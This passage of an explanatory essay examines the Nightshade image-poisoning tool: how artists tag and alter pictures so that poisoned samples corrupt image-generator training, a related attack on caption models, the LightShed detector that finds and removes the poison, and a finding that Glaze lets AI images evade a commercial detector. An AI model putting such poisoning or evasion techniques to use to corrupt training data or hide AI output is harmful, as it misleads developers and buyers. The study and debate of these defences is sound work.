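Press accounts sometimes confuse the Nightshade paper with the app. The team put the paper online in October 2023, but artists could not yet use the tool when Shan gave an interview to The Markup (2023) that November. The app came out on 18 January 2024, according to DailyAI's *Nightshade registers 250,000+ downloads within days of release* (2024).

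Users downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in the first five days. Zhao had expected a lot of interest, but called the response "simply beyond anything we imagined", according to The Week's *Nightshade*. The total had passed 2 million by March 2025. In June 2025, the University of Cambridge put combined downloads of Glaze and Nightshade at almost nine million. These figures don't measure how many poisoned pictures are online, or how many of them developers have scraped.

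Nightshade runs on the artist's own computer and suggests a one-word tag for the main subject of a picture, such as "car", which the artist corrects if necessary. The University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* explains that the attack is strongest if every picture of a car changes in the same way, for example towards a cow. The tag should also appear near the picture online, in a caption or in the hidden description that websites attach to images. Artists can choose a lower intensity if the changes are too visible. Those who want both tools should run Nightshade before Glaze, since the two interfere slightly with each other.

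The attack is probably weaker in real use than it was in the experiments. The researchers chose captions that focused on their target and knew that every poisoned picture would reach the model. Artists tag whatever they have drawn, and their pictures cover many subjects, so one company's training set might never contain 100 poisoned samples of a rare subject.

### Newer models and LightShed

No one has publicly documented Nightshade damaging a commercial model. Shan's evidence comes entirely from models his team trained or updated. An outsider would find such damage hard to prove, since a bad picture can have many causes and companies seldom disclose what they train on. A company that noticed a problem could go back to an earlier version of its model. The team told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about the attack before the paper appeared.

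Some critics doubted from the start that Nightshade would work outside the lab. au Web Portal's *画像に「毒」を盛ることでAIによる画像学習を防止するツール「Nightshade」が一般公開され誰でも使用可能に* (2024), a Japanese article from the week of the app's release, quotes an assessment that Nightshade hardly works on the previous generation of training methods and not at all on the latest. This evidence is weak compared with the team's experiments, but those experiments don't cover later models either.

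Later research has extended poisoning to other parts of the training process. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes an attack on the models that write captions, which would corrupt the text as well as the pictures. The attack could matter for developers who rely on machine-written captions, but it differs from Nightshade and doesn't show that Nightshade still works on their models.

The best evidence against Nightshade comes from Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025). *LightShed* identified 99.98% of Nightshade images and raised no false alarms on clean ones. By comparison, Shan's filters had missed more than half of the poisoned images while discarding a tenth of the clean ones. LightShed could also remove the poison, making the images usable for training again. The team presented the work in August 2025. TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) reports their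 conclusion that Glaze and Nightshade offer "only a false sense of protection". Phillip Rieger, one of the researchers, told Fast Company Middle East that they meant to show that people shouldn't trust the tools blindly, not to attack artists or the tools. The team shares its code only on request and for research.

Shan argues that a developer who detects a poisoned picture will probably leave it out of training, which is what its owner wanted. Nightshade would then work as a "do-not-train" filter that is harder to ignore than an opt-out signal. This is a good argument if the developer only detects the poison, but it fails if the developer uses LightShed to remove the poison and trains on the picture anyway.

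Nightshade is less effective at discouraging scraping if developers can easily filter out the poisoned pictures. The user guide advises artists not to label a picture as "Nightshaded" online because developers would then exclude it. Exclusion is enough for an artist who only wants to stay out of the dataset, but it does no damage to the model. Developers still have to check millions or billions of images, which Shan sees as an advantage of Nightshade.

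## Shan's argument about consent, power and the role of research

Shan explains the reasoning behind his tools in the first and last chapters of his dissertation and in interviews. He argues that much of the harm from generative AI begins when companies take data without consent, and that opt-outs, privacy-preserving training and the law currently do too little to protect creators. Tools that work without AI companies' cooperation can make scraping more expensive and riskier, and he hopes this pressure will lead companies to ask permission and pay for data.

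### Data taken without consent

When a reporter from Chicago magazine asked about his research on generative AI, Shan corrected the phrase to "exploitive generative AI". In his dissertation, he blames this exploitation on how companies collect data. Some trained models on pirated books, bought datasets from brokers or rewrote their terms of service to allow training on customers' posts. The resulting models can reveal email addresses and medical details from the training data, and let people sell pictures in the style of artists who never agreed to have their work used for training.

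Asking for consent would prevent some of these harms, since a model can't leak a medical record that its developer never collected. But Shan also lists misinformation, disruption to education and floods of low-quality content, and a model trained entirely on licensed data could cause all of these. It could also replace artists. Jordan Hetzer, a New York art director, told Chicago magazine that he uses Midjourney for early ideas that a junior designer would have supplied five years ago. The junior designer loses that work even if the artists whose images trained the model were paid.

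Hetzer sees nothing wrong with building on existing styles, which he says "aren't anybody's". US copyright law partly supports his view, because it protects particular pictures and not a manner of painting. Shan objects that people who imitate artists' styles also "take their profits", as he told the University of Chicago. This is a moral claim about consent that goes further than the law.

### Opt-out signals

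Website owners most commonly signal an opt-out with robots.txt, a file listing the pages that crawlers (programs that download web pages) may visit. Shan writes that some crawlers obey it but many ignore it. It also covers only the original site, so artists would have to find every copy of their work elsewhere and opt out there too. Opting out doesn't remove a picture from a model that has already learned from it.

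Shan's source for the claim about crawlers is *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Emily Wenger, who also co-wrote the Glaze paper. The researchers gave a university website increasingly strict robots.txt files, the last of which banned most crawlers from every page. Shan was third of six authors on a similar study, *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024). That team set up two websites that banned AI crawlers and recorded over six months which ones downloaded pages anyway.

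| Crawler | Company | Requests that obeyed a total ban (Kim and colleagues) | Behaviour on the test sites (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 100% | Obeyed |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 100% | Obeyed |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | 100% | Obeyed |
| Applebot | Apple | 4% | Obeyed |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 3% | Ignored the ban |

Most of the large companies' crawlers obeyed, so Shan's statement that developers "frequently" ignore opt-outs is too broad. The conflicting results for Applebot may come from impostors, since some scrapers pretend to be a well-known crawler. Programs that don't say who runs them complied much less often. Automated browsers of a kind scrapers often use obeyed the total ban only 1% of the time. Liu and colleagues also tested 23 third-party crawlers that fetch pages for apps inside ChatGPT, and only one read the file and obeyed it. But these crawlers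 fetch pages to answer users' questions, not mainly to collect training data.

Shan has better evidence for his claim that opt-outs are too hard to use. Of the 203 artists his team surveyed, 59% had never heard of robots.txt, although over 97% wanted some way to block AI crawlers. The team also examined 1,182 artists' websites. More than three quarters used one of eight hosting services, of which only the paid version of Wix let customers edit their robots.txt file. None of its customers in the sample had done so. Squarespace offered a simple button for refusing AI crawlers, and 17% of the artists there had turned it on.

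Shan concludes that low use of opt-outs "does not mean consent". *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026), a much larger study covering 3.4 million websites in five European countries, supports him. When a hosting or shop platform set an opt-out by default, 60% to 95% of its sites had one, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to switch it on themselves. Most people evidently keep the default setting, so an opt-out also doesn't prove that the owner objects to AI training. Platform defaults produced 78% of the opt-outs on the Czech list, and many of those owners may never have considered the question.

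Shan also calls compliance with opt-outs "completely optional", which is no longer true in the European Union. EU law allows companies to mine content they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has opted out in a machine-readable form. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect those opt-outs, as Lawenda explains.

### Differential privacy and the courts

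Differential privacy is a way of training a model so that no single example has much effect on the result. In its strictest form, a training method *M* must satisfy the following condition for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one picture, and for any set *S* of possible models:

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

Here ε measures how much privacy can be lost. If ε is 0.1, adding one picture makes any outcome at most about 11% more likely, so someone studying the finished model can't tell with confidence whether that picture was in the training data. Developers usually achieve this by limiting how far each example can change the model and adding random noise.

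Shan objects that the noise makes models worse, so companies have little reason to use the method, and that the method doesn't stop a model from learning an artist's style. The mathematics supports his point about style, because the guarantee covers one picture and weakens as the number of pictures grows. For 20 pictures by the same artist, the factor is e<sup>20ε</sup>, or about 7.4 when ε is 0.1. A developer could apply the guarantee to each artist's whole body of work, but this would take more noise, and the developer would still have to agree to it.

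Shan is more hopeful about the law, which he thinks may be the most effective way to rebalance power between creators and AI companies in the long run. But he worries that cases take years while the harm is immediate. Companies can also move abroad, and it is hard to prove that a model learned from a particular picture.

US courts have so far given creators mixed results. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies on fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. William Alsup held that Anthropic could train models on books it had bought, but that fair use did not cover its library of pirated copies. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had shown too little evidence of harm to the market for their books, but he warned that training without permission would be illegal in many cases. Shan cites news of Meta's victory as a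 sign that courts are expanding fair use, but leaves out Chhabria's warning.

Anthropic later settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. The court gave final approval in July 2026, less than two years after the authors sued. In September 2026 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled that ROSS Intelligence's use of summaries from its competitor Westlaw to train a legal search tool was not fair use. Westlaw's owner had sued in 2020, and ROSS had closed long before the ruling. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so the wider question of fair use in AI training remains open, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

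The ROSS case shows how slow the law can be, but the settlement cost Anthropic far more than poisoned images are known to have cost any AI company. Anthropic paid for piracy, though, not for training without consent. An illustrator whose pictures a crawler copied from a public website can't rely on either case. Karla Ortiz's lawsuit against image-generator companies, filed in January 2023, was still pending in March 2025.

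### From poison to payment

Shan argues that creators need more than opt-out requests, because small AI companies have little incentive to honour them and outsiders cannot reliably check whether any company does. Nightshade is meant to make ignoring opt-outs risky. Shan suggests that companies that own images could coordinate their use of it. Disney, for example, might poison its pictures of Cinderella and agree with other owners on how to poison "mermaid". He told the University of Chicago that he hoped Nightshade would persuade AI companies to "not just take data and train their models without asking for ...".

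A company that worries about poison can pay for clean pictures or filter out the poisoned ones. Filtering is the better choice if its cost, including damage from any poison it misses, is lower than the price of a licence. LightShed detected nearly every Nightshade image in tests, which suggests that it would miss little. A company with billions of pictures also loses almost nothing by leaving out one illustrator's 200. The illustrator's pictures then stay out of the model, as Shan intends, but nobody has a reason to offer a licence. Owners of large or irreplaceable collections have more bargaining power.

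Licensing deals fit this pattern. Liu and colleagues found that 484 popular websites stopped banning OpenAI's crawler between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to publishers that had announced licensing agreements with OpenAI, including Condé Nast and Dotdash Meredith. These publishers control many sites and had used robots.txt, the voluntary signal Shan considers weak. There is no sign that Glaze or Nightshade contributed to these deals. The crawler bans may not have either, since lifting a ban after a deal doesn't show that the ban led to it. Robots.txt also can't settle a price. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a web protocol covering consent and payment, describes it as a preference signal people are using in place of a licensing system.

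Shan writes that his tools "are not foolproof" and that capable opponents can get around them. He thinks they matter because they show that resistance is technically possible and because they raise the cost of taking data. He also points to their influence on public debate, including citations in policy discussions and legal cases.

That is a reasonable defence of the tools as a form of collective pressure, which can work even if many individual pictures go unprotected. It doesn't address the criticism that the tools give artists a false sense of security, because an artist whose cloak fails is still harmed.

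### Clark's "tussle space"

In the last chapter of his dissertation, Shan frames his work with an idea that the internet researcher David Clark introduced in 2002. Clark used the term **tussle space** for a technical system in which groups with conflicting interests keep competing to shape the design. Users, companies and governments want different things from the internet, and no design will satisfy them all. Clark thought engineers should expect this conflict and leave room for it. Email, for example, runs on shared standards, so people who dislike their provider can move to another and still write to the same friends.

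In Shan's reading, Clark wanted researchers to build systems in which competing groups can "push, resist, and negotiate". Such systems would show where control lies and leave people with alternatives. Shan thinks the internet's designers failed to plan for shifts in power. Google now handles nearly 90% of web searches, and Amazon runs more than 30% of cloud computing.

He argues that AI is concentrating power faster, because a few large companies already controlled the data, computing power and distribution when generative AI arrived. He says weaker groups have little say, and cites companies that claimed the right to train on users' posts and laid off ethics and safety staff. Fawkes and Glaze give people a defence, while Nightshade also gives them some leverage over a company that takes their data. He says the aim is to redistribute power, not to stop progress.

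Shan is less critical of generative AI than his adviser Ben Zhao, who told Chicago magazine that it is "truly the most useless of AI things". Shan writes that its promise "had not disappeared" by 2022 but that growing harms overshadowed it.

Nightshade doesn't fit Clark's idea well in one respect. Shan wants contests over power to be "structured, and transparent", but Nightshade works best when developers don't know which pictures contain poison. It also can't target large companies without also affecting universities and volunteer projects. A company with its own security team can probably filter out poison more easily than a small group can, so some of the harm may fall on the developers with the least power. Opt-outs raise a similar concern, as Kim and colleagues cite earlier research arguing that tighter restrictions on crawlers could make open training datasets worse.

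### Telling human art from AI images

Tools that anyone can use may also help people Shan did not mean to help. *Organic or Diffused* (Ha, Passananti and colleagues, 2024), on which Shan was fourth of seven authors, gives an example. The paper studies whether people and software can tell human art from AI images. This matters to buyers who pay extra for human work, and to AI developers, whose models can get worse if they train on too many AI images.

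The team collected 280 works from 53 artists, with their consent, and made 350 AI images in the same seven styles. The judges were 177 ordinary internet users, 3,803 professional artists, 13 expert artists experienced at spotting AI images, and several detection programs. Hive, a commercial detector, was the most accurate program.

| Judge | Overall accuracy | Human art mistaken for AI | AI images mistaken for human art |
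|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 59% | 41% | 41% |
| Professional artists | 75% | 24% | 25% |
| Expert artists | 83% | 21% | 15% |
| Hive | 98% | 0% | 3% |

Ordinary users did little better than chance. The experts looked for things a human artist would not do, such as painting white over dark in a watercolour, where the paint is transparent. They sometimes mistook a human artist's error for a sign of AI, as they did with the slightly misplaced shadow of a window latch in a painting of a moonlit bedroom.

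When the team applied Glaze to AI images at medium strength, the share that Hive detected fell from 97% to 70%. Someone selling AI pictures as human art could therefore use Glaze to hide where they came from. Hive misclassified only 3% of human works as AI after the team applied Glaze at high strength.

In a separate test on pictures altered with Glaze, experts missed 9% of the AI images and Hive missed 21%. Ha and colleagues recommend using people and software together. Combining Hive with one expert gave 93% accuracy on altered pictures, compared with 87% for Hive alone. On unaltered pictures, Hive alone did better than the combination, which scored 92%. The team used image generators from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for newer ones.

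### Audits and licences

Shan's plans address some of the gaps in his argument. The auditing tools he wants to build for regulators would help with the problem of proof he sees in copyright cases, if they could show what a company had trained on. The licensing systems he plans would give companies a way to pay for data. He told the University of Chicago that he wanted to discuss the necessary rules with agencies in the US and the EU. Glaze would stay free for artists, while media companies might help pay for further work on Nightshade.

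Shan believes regulators need advice from people outside the industry. "There are very few technologists who are not associated with these companies," he told Chicago magazine. Asked whether opposing large technology companies could hurt his career, he said his personal risk mattered less than what was at stake.

Unlike Glaze and Nightshade, these plans depend on AI companies. An artist can alter a picture without asking anyone, but a licensing system needs developers willing to buy licenses. Auditors would often need training records that companies seldom publish, and regulators may have to compel companies to provide them.
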